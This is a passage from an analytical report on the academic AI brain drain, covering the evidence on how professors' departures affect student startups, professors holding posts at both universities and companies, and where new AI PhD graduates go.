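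The deep-learning result fits this explanation well, because in the early 2010s few people could teach the subject and students could not easily learn it elsewhere. The weaker effect on founders with only a bachelor's degree also fits, since introductory courses are the easiest to reassign.

The timing fits less well, because "four to six years before graduation" means different things for different degrees:

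| Degree | Typical length | When the professor left |
|---|---|---|
| Master's | 2 years | 2–4 years before the student arrived |
| Bachelor's | 4 years | Up to 2 years before the student arrived |
| Doctorate | 5–6 years | Mostly in the student's first two years |

Doctoral students had therefore usually met the professor, who left around the time they were choosing an adviser. The effect on these students could come from having to work with a different adviser on a different topic.

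The researchers argue that recent departures reduced funding only because master's students arrive so late. As further evidence, they report that the effect of recent departures was no longer statistically significant when they left out founders with master's degrees. But the estimate grew in size, from −7.9 to −11.1, and lost significance because only 138 observations remained.

#### Fewer AI students

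A simpler explanation is that the department had fewer AI students. The regression uses the total number of founders and doesn't control for how many people were studying AI. A department that loses an AI professor will probably admit fewer doctoral students in the field that year, so fewer will graduate five or six years later. This would produce the observed delay even if the remaining students learned as much as before. But it would not explain why the startups raised less money.

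#### Weaker applicants

The researchers tested whether good applicants avoid a department that has just lost its best-known professor. They collected the names of 424 AI doctoral students who had won prestigious fellowships, such as those of the National Science Foundation and Google, within two years of starting. Universities that had recently lost AI professors did not enrol fewer of these students.

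This is reasonable evidence against a large fall in the quality of doctoral students, and some evidence against a fall in their number. It doesn't cover master's students, who made up a third of the founders. Fellowship committees also look for promising researchers, who are not necessarily the people most likely to start a company.

#### Lost contacts and reputation

Students may found fewer companies because departing professors no longer introduce them to investors. Gofman and Jin thought this explanation unlikely because a professor's contacts would mostly be local, and founders who moved away were affected more. The second point is shaky, as the estimates above show. The first is doubtful for famous AI professors, because a Carnegie Mellon professor whom Google wants to hire probably knows investors in California.

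*Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) studies 1,757 AI graduates of top American doctoral programmes and describes universities as intermediaries that link students from abroad to American firms. Programmes that connect students with employers may well connect them with investors and co-founders too, which is another reason to take contacts seriously.

The researchers did not test reputation directly. A degree from a department with a famous deep-learning group may impress investors who cannot judge the technology themselves, and may impress them less once the group has gone. Lost reputation would explain the funding result, the concentration in top departments and the importance of deep learning about as well as lost knowledge does. Controlling for department ranking removes only part of any reputation effect, because the ranking covers all of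 computer science.

Funding by type of founder is also consistent with both explanations. Series A rounds averaged $9.3 million for founders with bachelor's degrees, $12.4 million for those with master's degrees, $16.1 million for those with doctorates and $19.8 million for professors. The researchers interpret this as evidence that academic knowledge helps founders raise money, but doctorates and professorships could also attract investors as credentials.

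#### Better jobs

Students may have founded fewer companies because they had better job offers. A professor who joins a company can recruit from their old department, and a student who is offered an attractive salary gives up more by starting a firm. The researchers doubt this explanation because the effect should then appear quickly, and because recruiters already knew about the top universities. They also found that money raised by departed professors' own startups, which could have paid for hiring students, had no clear effect on how many students became founders.

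Only 62 of the 211 professors founded startups. The others joined companies whose hiring the study did not track, and a new laboratory might take several years to start recruiting regularly from one department. If this happened, some students who would otherwise have founded companies took well-paid jobs instead.

Lost knowledge is probably part of the explanation, and the deep-learning result is the main evidence for it. Smaller AI groups may matter just as much for doctoral founders, and reputation is a strong alternative explanation for the effect on funding. The researchers call lost knowledge the "most consistent explanation". That is a fair ranking of the possibilities they considered, but they did not measure what any student knew.

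### How readers have used the study

Metz (2019) reported on the first draft in *The New York Times* the day it was released, and made the broad claim that the migration of professors had hurt students' prospects after college. The article attributed the 13% figure to "a significant increase" in departures. Few readers would have understood that this meant a fraction of one professor.

A Google spokesman replied that the company had given more than $250 million to academic research since 2005 and hosted over 30 visiting academics a year, and that many professors had returned to their universities. None of this contradicts the finding about startups. The economist Joshua Graff Zivin made the better objection that students who don't start firms may still work in AI.

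The study has no data on what students learned, their grades, the quality of their theses, their wages or whether they found jobs. Mishra and colleagues listed the job outcomes of AI students as a subject for future research. Founders are a tiny minority of students, about 56 a year from all 84 universities, and the study has no results for the rest. A graduate who joins a company instead of founding one may be better off.

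Policy researchers quickly began using the findings. Gofman lists the US National Security Commission on AI, the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security among those that used them. AI Index (2021), Stanford's annual collection of AI statistics, devoted a section to them and described a chilling effect on future entrepreneurs.

Some later writers have claimed more than the study supports. Ruff (2026), in *From Campus to Community Part Two*, calls the study the "clearest evidence" of a crisis for open-source software, and argues that each departure removes the person who would have trained the next ten experts, so the damage compounds. The researchers did not study open-source software, count the students a professor would have trained, or test whether the damage grows from one class to the next.

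The published article, *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), had 54 citations in Scopus when the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Gofman's employer, last updated its page. But nobody seems to have replicated the analysis or published a detailed critique. Later work on the brain drain has mostly been about the professors and other researchers who move. For example, Jurowetzki and colleagues' *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* covers the novelty and impact of the movers' own papers, not what happens to their students.

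### Do results from before 2018 apply to frontier labs?

The main result is based on professors who left between 2004 and 2014, because it concerns departures four to six years before students graduated, and the last students in the study graduated in 2018. Uber's hiring at Carnegie Mellon and the 80 departures of 2017 and 2018 came later. The estimate probably depends on a few dozen tenured professors who left before deep learning was widely known.

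Those professors took away knowledge that companies did not yet have. In 2026 much of the newest knowledge is inside *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable models. Ruff notes that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, up from around 60% two years earlier. Students may lose less when a professor leaves now, because they can learn more of what the professor knows by joining a lab or, in some cases, by using its products. But students who want to understand how these models work without signing a confidentiality agreement have fewer people to ask.

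Starting a company has also become easier. *AI as Cofounder*, a study of new firms after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, compared areas that had many AI patents before 2019 with areas that had few. The patent-rich areas gained about five extra new firms per quarter, a large increase given the sample average of 4.82. All of the growth was in small firms, while the number of large new firms fell. *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, an unfinished study by Marchesi and Tang, found a similar rise in new firms in American industries where AI could help with more of the work.

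A founder who builds on somebody else's model, such as a student selling legal software, needs less of what a deep-learning professor teaches, so a departure may now matter less to them. The effect may still be large for a student trying to design a new kind of model. Local expertise still matters, since the growth reported in *AI as Cofounder* was strongest where people already knew about AI.

Akcigit and colleagues also found that industry pay has been rising, which would make many new graduates hesitate to start a company. If professors' departures and job offers to graduates both rise at the same universities, a simple repeat of the study would find fewer founders and might wrongly attribute the drop to the departures.

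How much harm the current departures do could depend on replacement hires. If Gofman's unpublished result is right, a department that quickly hires someone equally good has no measurable loss. A few universities have the money to try this, but most departments do not. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) describes a $2 billion plan at Johns Hopkins University to hire more than 100 tenure-track professors and enrol 750 doctoral students over five years.

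Researchers could already repeat the study with the much larger wave of departures in 2017 and 2018 by looking at students who graduated four to six years later, between 2021 and 2024. They would have to allow for the release of ChatGPT during that period, which probably helped AI-heavy universities more than others. The departures of 2026 will take longer to assess. If the same delay applies, they will affect students who graduate between 2030 and 2032, and most of those students' companies will not exist until a couple of years later.

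## Can a professor serve a university and a company at the same time?

A university may not lose much less when a professor takes a post shared with a company than when one resigns, even though the professor stays on the faculty and keeps some students. This would follow if Gofman is right that partial departures harmed student startups more than full ones. AI professors have disagreed about dual affiliation, most publicly in the summer of 2018, when Facebook was recruiting at several universities at once.

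### How professors divide the week

| Arrangement | Days a week left for the university | Usual university pay |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 4 | Full |
| Running a startup while in post | 4 on paper | Full |
| One-third leave | About 3⅓ | Two-thirds |
| 50/50 | 2½ | Half |
| 80/20 | 1 | A fifth |

The 80/20 week is the most controversial arrangement. LeCun spent 80% of his time at Facebook and the rest at New York University, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, also spent most of the week at Facebook while advising Berkeley students.

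One day a week at the university is very little time for an adviser with six doctoral students, the number in the hypothetical department. Meeting each student for an hour takes six of the day's eight hours, which leaves two for lectures, drafts, recommendation letters and committees. In a 50/50 week, the same meetings leave 14 hours. Many professors work more than 40 hours a week and see some students in groups, but a professor with an 80/20 week would still have to give up most teaching or take fewer students.

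The University of Washington's computer science school has unusually detailed rules. UIDP, an association that promotes university-industry partnerships, describes them favourably in *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024). The university's ordinary leave policy covers the first two years. After that, a professor can apply to take up to 33% leave indefinitely, or up to 50% for four years. After four years at 50%, the professor must either cut the leave to 33% or resign half of the university post. The school reviews each case annually.

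Resigning half a post has an advantage for the department because, unlike half leave, it frees part of a position. If two professors do so, the department could ask to fill the equivalent of one full position.

In January 2024, 19 of the school's 75 tenure-track professors were sharing their time with companies such as Google Cloud, Meta and Nvidia. The school was giving up the equivalent of about six full-time professors if all 19 were on one-third leave, and nine or ten if all were on half leave.

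### Who owns the results, and what students may work on

A professor with two employers has usually promised inventions to both. The contracts are meant to separate the two jobs by project, working hours or whose equipment the professor used. That is difficult when both jobs concern the same subject and the professor has an idea outside working hours.

The exact wording of these contracts matters. In 2011, Stanford lost a patent case in the US Supreme Court after one of its researchers had signed two conflicting agreements. In the first, the researcher promised to assign future inventions to Stanford, but the second, signed during a visit to a biotechnology company, transferred them to that company immediately.

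LeCun told reporters that Facebook was "not too possessive about IP" and did not use its patents to stop others from using its technology, according to GeekWire. At Washington, IP ownership has caused less concern than *conflict of commitment*, in which one job takes time the professor owes to the other. UIDP's *Joint Faculty Employment Between Companies and Universities* offers sample forms that universities can use for leave requests and approval of outside paid work.

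A doctoral student has normally signed no agreement with the adviser's company and can work on any topic the adviser and department accept. The student has less freedom if the project uses the company's money, data or processors. In 2018, Facebook offered to support students who worked jointly with its researchers and their own professors, or who worked under their professors on topics that interested the company. In a later programme at Berkeley, each student worked with a faculty adviser and a Facebook researcher, under what Facebook called an open-science framework.

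These terms were fairly generous, but they favoured some topics over others. A student who wanted to study how social networks harm teenagers, for example, would probably not have found a sponsor this way.

### The 2018 dispute

In July 2018, Facebook opened an AI laboratory in Pittsburgh and announced that it had hired professors from Carnegie Mellon, Washington, Oxford and Berkeley, all of whom would keep their university posts part-time. LeCun named eight others with similar arrangements, including himself, and argued that these arrangements let professors continue teaching, advising and publishing. The announcement named 13 people at ten universities.

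Benjamin Recht and Alexei Efros of Berkeley and David Forsyth of the University of Illinois replied with an essay, *You Cannot Serve Two Masters*, arguing that dual affiliation harms students and holds back research and innovation. Recht and Efros were colleagues of Malik, who had just taken one of these posts.

The disagreement involves several separate questions, and the evidence since 2018 favours different sides on different ones.

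#### Time

LeCun compared dual affiliation to the way many professors of medicine, law and business work. The comparison with medicine fits less well than it seems to, because a professor of surgery who operates at a teaching hospital often teaches students as part of that job, whereas students have little access to a professor who spends four days a week in a company's office.

Some professors have taken company posts to escape university duties. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, who joined Google's DeepMind, said the main attraction was doing research full-time "without the drain of other academic duties", according to *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* (Matthews, 2018). He did not say which duties, but for most professors they include teaching.

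A company job can also take up more of a professor's week over time. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who was also Uber's chief scientist, was about to move to San Francisco in 2018 because the Uber job demanded more and more time. Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told Verizon that some professors who also worked as technology vice presidents had found that the company monopolised their time.

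LeCun later accepted part of the objection. In an interview in RSIP Vision's *ICCV Daily 2023* (2023), he advised early-career researchers against holding two posts, because they need to build up a group, students and publications and "can't do this if you split your time". He also said that Facebook's laboratory took part-time professors only if they had tenure, and preferred very senior ones.

That rule protects young professors' careers, but it does less for students. A senior professor with an established reputation can publish less for a few years without much harm to their career, but their third-year student still needs someone to read drafts.

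#### Loyalty and openness

Oren Etzioni, then head of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, pointed out that corporate researchers are also accountable to the corporation. Malik replied that Facebook's researchers chose their own topics and could publish results that reflected badly on the company.

Martin Stratmann, then president of Germany's Max Planck Society, told Matthews that its researchers could not hold joint appointments, because the society wanted to set its own ethical rules. Shanahan had worried about losing the freedom to speak to the press, but after a year at DeepMind he reported "so far, so good". A DeepMind spokeswoman did not answer questions about whether people with joint posts faced restrictions on publishing.

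Banning professors from holding posts at both a university and a company would not make them fully independent of companies. Andrew Moore, who was dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon and had no company job at the time, admitted he was reluctant to criticise a company publicly over a minor frustration because the university usually had a larger relationship with it.

The stronger objection is that the professor's freedom depends on a policy the company can change. In 2018 LeCun contrasted Facebook with firms that hired professors full-time and kept them "behind a wall of non-disclosure agreements", as Brackett reported. Facebook, since renamed Meta, later tightened its controls on research publications, which its researchers saw as a limit on their academic freedom, according to The Decoder. LeCun also reportedly struggled to get money for basic research there. In October 2025 the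 company cut about 600 AI jobs, and by November LeCun was planning to leave, as Smith (2025) reported.

LeCun's description of Facebook may well have been accurate in 2018, but a student who started a doctorate that autumn because of the company's openness could not count on that openness lasting until graduation.

#### Data, compute and better research

Facebook promised students large-scale computing and more collaborators. It also gave millions of dollars to the universities it hired from, so that professors could spend less time raising money. It expanded its Paris programme from 15 to 40 doctoral students and paid for ten servers for French public institutions. These are real benefits, especially for students whose department has few processors. The Berkeley programme was small by comparison, with at most eight joint projects a year.

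The best evidence on research quality comes from *I, Google* (Yue, 2023), which studied 3,965 AI researchers with posts at both a university and a company. At top AI conferences, papers with a company's involvement averaged 115 citations, compared with 38 for other papers. Most of the gap arose because companies hire stronger researchers, so Yue also compared papers that the same person wrote with a university team and with a company team. The company papers still received 12% to 44% more citations, depending on the method.

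Company involvement raised citations by 7% for papers near the bottom of the citation distribution, 10% for those in the middle and 16% for those near the top. The increase was larger at firms that published more research. Yue concluded that access to a firm's resources usually outweighs the limits the firm puts on research.

This supports LeCun's claim that shared posts can produce good science, but it may be bad for students. If a professor has two ideas and takes the better one to the company, where engineers can test it on thousands of processors, the company paper will receive more citations partly because the university team got the weaker idea. Comparing papers by the same researcher cannot rule this out.

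Yue also found that company involvement moved researchers towards computer science, engineering and language processing, and away from joint work with medicine, biochemistry and physics. Students in a professor's university group may not make the same shift, but one who joined to work on medical imaging could find that the adviser has lost interest in it.

#### Keeping professors who would otherwise resign

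Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington defended shared appointments on practical grounds, saying that "having half a faculty member is better than having zero." He had already called the recruitment of top professors a tragedy of the commons in 2018, so he was well aware of the damage. Moore had similar reasons for welcoming Facebook's Pittsburgh laboratory in a statement from Carnegie Mellon University. He told Matthews that 10 to 15 of the school's roughly 200 academics left for industry each year, while only about five moved from industry to the school. These figures cover the whole school, a much broader group than the AI professors Gofman and Jin counted.

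Lazowska's comparison assumes that the professor would otherwise have resigned, but some people who accept a shared post would have stayed full-time. If a 50/50 post keeps someone who was about to leave, the university gains half a professor. If it goes to someone who would have stayed, the university loses half. It therefore comes out ahead only if more than half of the people who take these posts would otherwise have resigned:

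| Arrangement | Share who must otherwise have resigned for the university to gain |
|---|---|
| One-third leave | More than 33% |
| 50/50 | More than 50% |
| 80/20 | More than 80% |

This calculation leaves out the salary the university saves and any money the company donates, which would lower the thresholds, and the difficulty of hiring a successor while the professor keeps the post, which would raise them. Nobody knows the true shares, but the 80/20 week is much harder to justify than Washington's one-third leave. Etzioni suggested a 50/50 split as a compromise, though the critics who spoke to Axios preferred that companies fund university chairs, fellowships and grants.

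Some professors have held both positions. DeepMind recruited seven academics from Oxford in 2014, and three of them remained professors there. Google gave their departments a seven-figure sum. LeCun kept his New York University post throughout his 12 years at Facebook and Meta, and still held it after leaving the company, according to Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*. He had joined Facebook partly because it let him work part-time at the university and have a laboratory just up the street, according to an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science. The university might well have lost him in 2013 without this arrangement.

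Facebook also said it protected departments by hiring only one or two people from each university. *Facebook's Pursuit of AI Smarts Leads It to Opening New Research Labs* (Vanian, 2018) quotes LeCun as saying it would be "stupid" to "kill the pipeline" of students the company might later hire. The limit was not strict, since Carnegie Mellon had two professors on the 2018 list and a third, Yaser Sheikh, had split his week between the university and another Facebook laboratory since 2015.

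Even a strict limit on how many professors each company hires would not protect a department from several companies recruiting at once. Washington reached 19 shared professors without any single company needing to hire a large part of the faculty. A department that wants to limit the total has to set that limit itself.

On the whole, the critics were right about the demands on a professor's time, and right that students can't rely on a company's promise of openness for the length of a doctorate. LeCun was right that shared posts can keep valuable people at a university and produce influential research. A one-third leave therefore seems defensible if the students have a second adviser, but an 80/20 week is hard to justify for a professor who still takes new doctoral students.

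### How common are second jobs?

American payroll records show a modest rise in second jobs. Akcigit and colleagues looked at AI researchers whose highest-paid job was at a university and compared 2001–2016 with 2017–2021:

| | 2001–2016 | 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Held more than one job | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| Share of earnings from second jobs in industry | 6.3% | 7.6% |

Across all fields, the share of scientists with more than one job did not change, and second jobs still provided about 5% of income. The rise therefore seems specific to AI, but it is only 16 more people per thousand.

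The true figures are probably higher because the study's state insurance records cover only employees' wages. American companies report payments to consultants and contractors on Form 1099, which does not go to the state insurance system. If a professor earns $150,000 from a university and $40,000 from consulting, the records show only the university job, although consulting provides 21% of the total.

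The records also omit most of what founders gain from their own companies. A founder who takes shares but no salary appears in them as having no second job.

The 11.5% also leaves out many of the professors whose second job takes the most time away from students, because the study assigns each person to the sector of their highest-paid job. This affects the posts at the centre of the 2018 dispute. A professor with an 80/20 week almost certainly earns more from the company, so the study would count that person as working in industry. It would do the same for many people with a 50/50 week, because companies pay so much more.

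The 11.5% figure also covers postdocs and many doctoral students, and a student's company internship could count as a second job if the university was still paying the student. So it is good evidence that mixing university and outside work has become more common in AI, but it doesn't show how many professors hold shared posts.

### Professors with their own companies

A professor who founds a company has divided loyalties in a different way. A professor employed by Meta gains little if one student's project helps Meta, but a founder who owns a fifth of a startup could become rich from a project that helps the startup.

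The conflict is sharpest when the adviser's company also employs the student. Suppose a student invents a better way for robots to grip soft objects and wants to publish it in May and graduate in June. The company would benefit if the student kept the method secret until the company had filed a patent application, and stayed another year to make the method work in a warehouse. The adviser owns shares in the company and also decides whether the thesis is ready, so even an honest adviser may be too quick to conclude that it needs more work.

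Owning shares in an adviser's company can also lead a student to neglect or abandon the dissertation. The adviser would normally warn against this, but stands to gain if the student works for the company full-time. It is hard for a student without shares to refuse unpaid work for the company, because the adviser who owns it will write the student's recommendation letter.

American research funders require universities to have rules on financial conflicts of interest. The details differ, but the usual procedure has these steps:

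1. The professor discloses the shareholding, any position in the company and any plan to involve students.
2. A committee or administrator decides whether the interest could affect the professor's research or supervision.
3. If it could, the university forbids the arrangement or sets conditions in a written *management plan*.
4. Someone without a stake in the company checks, usually once a year, that the professor is following the plan.

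To protect students, a plan commonly requires an independent co-adviser or committee chair, freedom to publish the thesis, and a clear separation between university work and company work. For its shared posts, Washington similarly gives an additional faculty adviser to any student who works with a professor on the professor's company research. Lazowska said the school had had "no significant problems" with its arrangements, though an administrator may not hear about every problem.

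These rules depend on people speaking up. The university knows only what the professor discloses, and a student who thinks the adviser is delaying graduation has to complain about the person whose support they need most. The independent co-adviser may also be a close friend of the founder. A better plan would give the student a named contact outside the department and let the co-adviser alone decide when the thesis is ready.

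Conflict-of-interest rules also do little about lost attention, since an adviser can disclose every shareholding and still be too busy to meet students. Lost attention may be why founders' students published less in Roche's study.

Recent AI and robotics companies show how much the relationship between founders and students varies:

- **Covariant.** Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley founded this warehouse robotics company in 2017 with researchers from Abbeel's own group, including the doctoral students Peter Chen and Rocky Duan. Chen became chief executive, so the student was running a company in which the adviser was a partner. Amazon hired all three in 2024.
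- **Physical Intelligence.** Sergey Levine of Berkeley and Chelsea Finn of Stanford were among the founders of this robotics company in 2024. Levine had been one of Finn's doctoral advisers, but Finn was already a professor by then and no longer needed Levine's approval to graduate.
- **AMI Labs.** LeCun founded this AI company after leaving Meta and became its executive chairman while remaining a professor at New York University. A chairman may have more time for students than a chief executive, but the title alone does not show how LeCun divides the week.

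None of this suggests that these founders treated students badly. Chen and Duan benefited greatly from working with their adviser, and a ban on such companies would have denied them that opportunity. But only at Covariant was someone clearly both adviser and business partner, and this is the kind of case where it matters most that someone else judges the thesis.

### Do frontier labs still allow shared posts?

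Professors gave Sternlicht conflicting answers in June 2025 about whether shared posts had become less common. Some said companies and universities arranged them as often as before. Anasse Bari of New York University said they had declined because companies were offering millions of dollars for full-time commitment and focusing more on proprietary work.

Both could be right about different employers. Washington's 19 shared professors were working with companies more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so joint appointments were still possible then. But the companies UIDP named, Google Cloud, Meta and Nvidia, are large and do many kinds of research. A professor can spend two days a week there on chip design or computer vision without seeing how the company trains its best language model.

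The departures of 2026 fit Bari's account better. None of the professors in the ten well-documented cases is known to hold a shared post, although the terms are unclear in four of them. Most of these professors are famous and companies wanted them badly, so less prominent professors may still be making part-time arrangements that journalists don't report.

In an undated job advertisement, *Visiting Faculty, AI and Systems Co-design Team*, Meta seeks tenured or tenure-track computer scientists who will share their results inside the company and publish them outside. The advertisement shows that Meta has recruited serving faculty, but not that the company currently lets them split the week between Meta and their university or supervise students.

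Frontier labs have good reasons to prefer full-time staff. Their most valuable knowledge is often a training method that a competitor could copy, and a professor who meets doctoral students every week has many chances to reveal it. Progress is also so fast that someone who is away half the week may struggle to lead a project. Shared posts have probably become rare on teams that train the most capable models, while remaining available in hardware, robotics and other research that companies are still willing to publish.

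## How have the career prospects of doctoral students changed?

New AI PhD graduates from North American universities are about twice as likely to join a company as to take an academic job. In 2011 the two paths were equally common. Most of the change came before the hiring wave of 2026, and part of it has reversed since 2022.

### Where new AI doctorates go

The press usually quotes figures for 2011 and 2022, which come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). One article from July 2026, 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), still stopped at 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes the series two years further:

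| Year | Industry | Academia | People entering industry | People entering academia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 40.9% | 41.6% | About 64 | About 64 |
| 2021 | 65.4% | 28.2% | 195 | 84 |
| 2022 | 70.7% | 20.0% | 280 | 79 |
| 2024 | 62.7% | 31.6% | 288 | 145 |

The text of the 2026 edition also puts the share of graduates going into industry at 77% in 2022, its peak, and 65% in 2024. These percentages exclude graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in "other" jobs, so they are not comparable with the older 70.7%.

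All these numbers come from the CRA's annual survey, in which departments report their graduates' specialities and first jobs. The AI figures cover people who specialised in AI or machine learning and took a first job in the United States or Canada. Robotics and computer vision form a separate category, so the figures leave out many people who would call themselves AI researchers. According to Siek and Batten, half of the 314 departments replied in 2024, compared with 69% in 2011. Those that replied gave no speciality for 545 of their 2,352 graduates, the same number as they listed under AI. The shares are therefore more reliable than the head counts.

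The academic share was low in 2022 mostly because companies hired more people. Five fewer people went into academia than the year before, while 85 more went into industry. The 2022 group graduated between mid-2021 and mid-2022, so the peak came before ChatGPT was released.

Stanford HAI writes that all the growth in new AI doctorates since 2022 has gone to academia and that this challenges the idea of a brain drain. "All" is a slight exaggeration, since the number of new AI doctorates in industry, academia and government grew by 80 between 2022 and 2024, and academia accounted for 66 of that increase. The claim is still a fair correction to articles that stop at 2022. But it concerns new graduates, and universities can hire more of them while losing the professors who trained them.

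Many academic jobs are temporary. Of the 145 AI graduates who went into academia in 2024, 62 were postdocs and only 38 had tenure-track posts. Those 38 were about 8% of all AI graduates with a known outcome. Graduates who join companies are now more likely to do research, the kind of work they trained for. In 2024, 213 of the 288 in industry (74%) had research jobs. In 2014, 52 of 85 (61%) did, according to the survey table that Boules and colleagues reprinted.

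The swing back towards universities may already be over. Across all computing subjects, the Computing Research Association found that industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% to 33.1% between 2024 and 2025. AI graduates may have followed a different pattern, but AI is the largest speciality.

A federal survey of the graduates themselves provides a check on these figures. More than 90% of graduates consistently respond, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). For 2024, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reports that 19.6% of new computing doctorates were going on to postdoctoral training. Among those with definite jobs other than postdocs, 63.0% were joining industry and 30.3% academia. Industry's share of the total was therefore roughly half,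 slightly below the CRA's number for the same year.

### Better options for graduates

Demand for people with AI doctorates remains very strong. Only five of the 459 graduates with a known outcome in 2024 were unemployed. Other young job-seekers are doing worse. 爱范儿 cites data from the investment firm SignalFire showing that new graduates made up 7% of hires at large technology companies in 2024, less than half their share in 2019. Most of these new graduates presumably had bachelor's or master's degrees.

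Fortune asked professors and department chairs whether large offers to new PhD graduates amount to a brain drain, and they disagreed. Some said the offers deplete the departments that train the next generation. Others saw universities as a thriving part of a booming labour market. Both groups can be right, because a graduate who chooses a company over a postdoc is probably better off even if the university is not. Because companies pay far more, even graduates who turn down an offer can benefit by using it to bargain.

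### Do fewer students want to be professors?

The share of AI doctoral graduates who enter academia has fallen since 2011, but the number who do has more than doubled, so it is hard to argue that students have lost interest in academic work.

The number entering academia fell earlier. Boules and colleagues noted in 2016 that two new computing PhDs were joining industry for every one entering academia, and attributed this mainly to fewer people choosing academia. The AI figures fit that explanation, as the number entering academia fell from about 64 in 2011 to 42 in 2015 before recovering. Students at the time reportedly thought industry offered quicker impact, more money and a "less complicated" life.

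Job statistics show where people ended up, which may not be where they wanted to work. Someone who applied for 30 faculty posts and then joined Google looks the same in the data as someone who never considered teaching. Roche's finding that founders' students were less likely to become professors suggests that an adviser's career can affect a student's, but it does not show whether those students chose another path or failed to get a faculty post.

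### Leaving before the degree

The Information reported that Naomi Saphra, a language-processing researcher about to become an assistant professor at Boston University, had received an "avalanche" of emails from prospective doctoral students long before the December deadline. Saphra planned to consider how likely applicants were to stay in the programme as well as how qualified they were, since some might soon leave for a company.

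A new professor can reasonably worry that doctoral students will leave early. A student who leaves in the third year has used two years of funding and supervision, and may be the only person who understands the project's code. But an application is weak evidence of whether someone will stay. Two company internships make an applicant look both more capable and more likely to leave, so an adviser who selects for loyalty may reject the strongest candidates. Applicants can also say they want to be professors when they don't.

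Saphra's account shows that at least one adviser has begun to plan for students leaving early, but not how common this is. The main survey, by the CRA, counts students who pass their qualifying and thesis examinations, but its published tables don't count those who leave.

The number of doctoral students who drop out cannot yet be calculated from enrolment figures, because the count of new students is incomplete. In the 63 departments that the Computing Research Association follows from year to year, total doctoral enrolment in computer science rose by about 5% in 2025, or roughly 480 students, to 10,056. But 1,446 new students arrived and 1,351 graduated, so enrolment should have risen by only 95 even if nobody had left without graduating. Some students must be entering in ways that the count misses, perhaps by moving up from a master's programme.

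In 2024, departments expected to award an average of 21.8 doctorates each the following year. Those that reported in 2025 had awarded an average of about 20.2. Students leaving before they finish could explain the shortfall, but so could students taking longer than expected, optimistic forecasts, or a different set of departments reporting.

The number of computer science doctorates reached a record in 2025, 16.1% above the year before, so there has been no mass departure of students. The drop-out rate may still have risen, because these graduates belonged to unusually large entering classes. If 80% of a class of 100 finish, the department awards 80 doctorates. If the next class has 130 students and only 70% finish, it awards 91.

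### How internships lead to jobs

Companies often get to know doctoral students through internships. A student typically spends a summer on a company team, working with a mentor on a problem that interests them both, and may publish a paper about it. The company learns far more about the student from three months of work than it would from an interview, and the student learns what research is like with much more compute. If both are satisfied, the company can offer a second internship, part-time work during term or a job after graduation.

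This route is old and very common. In a survey by Boules and colleagues, 95% of respondents reported internships hosted by companies, though the sample may have favoured people with industry ties. Boules and colleagues also observed that companies increasingly wanted to build technical skills in-house rather than acquire particular inventions. Internships suit that aim because the companies are mainly looking for people.

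Part-time work during term has a more obvious drawback, because a student who works for a company two days a week loses about 100 working days a year. This matters little if the work becomes a thesis chapter, but if it is confidential, the student may have nothing to show the committee. A job offer may also come before the dissertation is finished, and the student then has to write at weekends, give up the degree or persuade the company to wait.

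A professor's departure probably makes this route easier for the professor's own students, who gain a contact inside the company, but it could make the route harder for students who arrive later and have no adviser to introduce them. The CRA's tables record only the first job, so they don't show how many graduates had already worked for their new employer.

### Pressure on thesis topics

Stephen Casper, the Harvard professor who has ruled out jobs at AI companies, told Tiku that merely knowing these companies are hiring can restrict what people study and which policies they recommend.

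Suppose a student is choosing between a thesis on making large models cheaper to train and one on how companies exaggerate the results of their safety tests. Either could be good research, but the first would interest AI companies, while the second might embarrass a future employer. The first would therefore look safer to the student even if nobody warned against the second.

However, frontier labs also hire people to work on safety, as OpenAI did with Tsimerman, so a student can study the dangers of AI and remain employable. Criticizing a particular company's conduct is probably riskier for a student's career than researching a technical weakness that the company wants to fix.

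AI companies can still influence researchers who avoid company jobs. Casper, who is open to indirect funding from AI labs, said it was hard to do AI research "without ever touching something that's questionable". A student who never plans to leave academia may feel the same pressure if their adviser depends on such money.

Access to models also affects which topics doctoral students choose. Bharat Chandar and Frazier, who both decided against working at the labs, point out that lab staff use models months ahead of the public ones. A doctoral student outside the labs who studies the newest public model may therefore be studying one that its maker has already replaced. Chandar and Frazier call the concentration of expertise in the labs the "Silicon Tower", and report that friends and colleagues have left Stanford and the University of Texas to join it.

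Phillip Isola, who supervises AI students at MIT, is more hopeful. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026), he tells people who doubt they can contribute from outside a frontier lab that they may have more influence by working in public than in secret. His argument is persuasive for research that others can build on, such as open tools or independent evaluations. It is less persuasive for a student who wants to improve the largest models and can't afford to train one. Isola also has an interest in encouraging people to do PhDs, as does every professor who needs students.

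So far the evidence for pressure on students' choice of topics consists of observations by people close to it. Yue found that company ties drew researchers away from medicine and physics, which also suggests such pressure, but those researchers already held company posts. Students may also work on what companies want because they find it interesting.

### Who will be the next professors?

#### Applicants and places

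Doctoral programmes have plenty of applicants. In the departments that the Computing Research Association tracks, international applications rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025, to 29,071, and domestic applications rose by 44%, to 6,419. Some of the increase could come from people applying to more departments each.

The number of new students still fell 12.8%, from 3,419 in 2024 to 2,982 in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association. These figures cover a broader group of departments and all computing subjects. When applications rise and intake falls, the likely causes are a lack of money or advisers, or trouble getting accepted students into the country.

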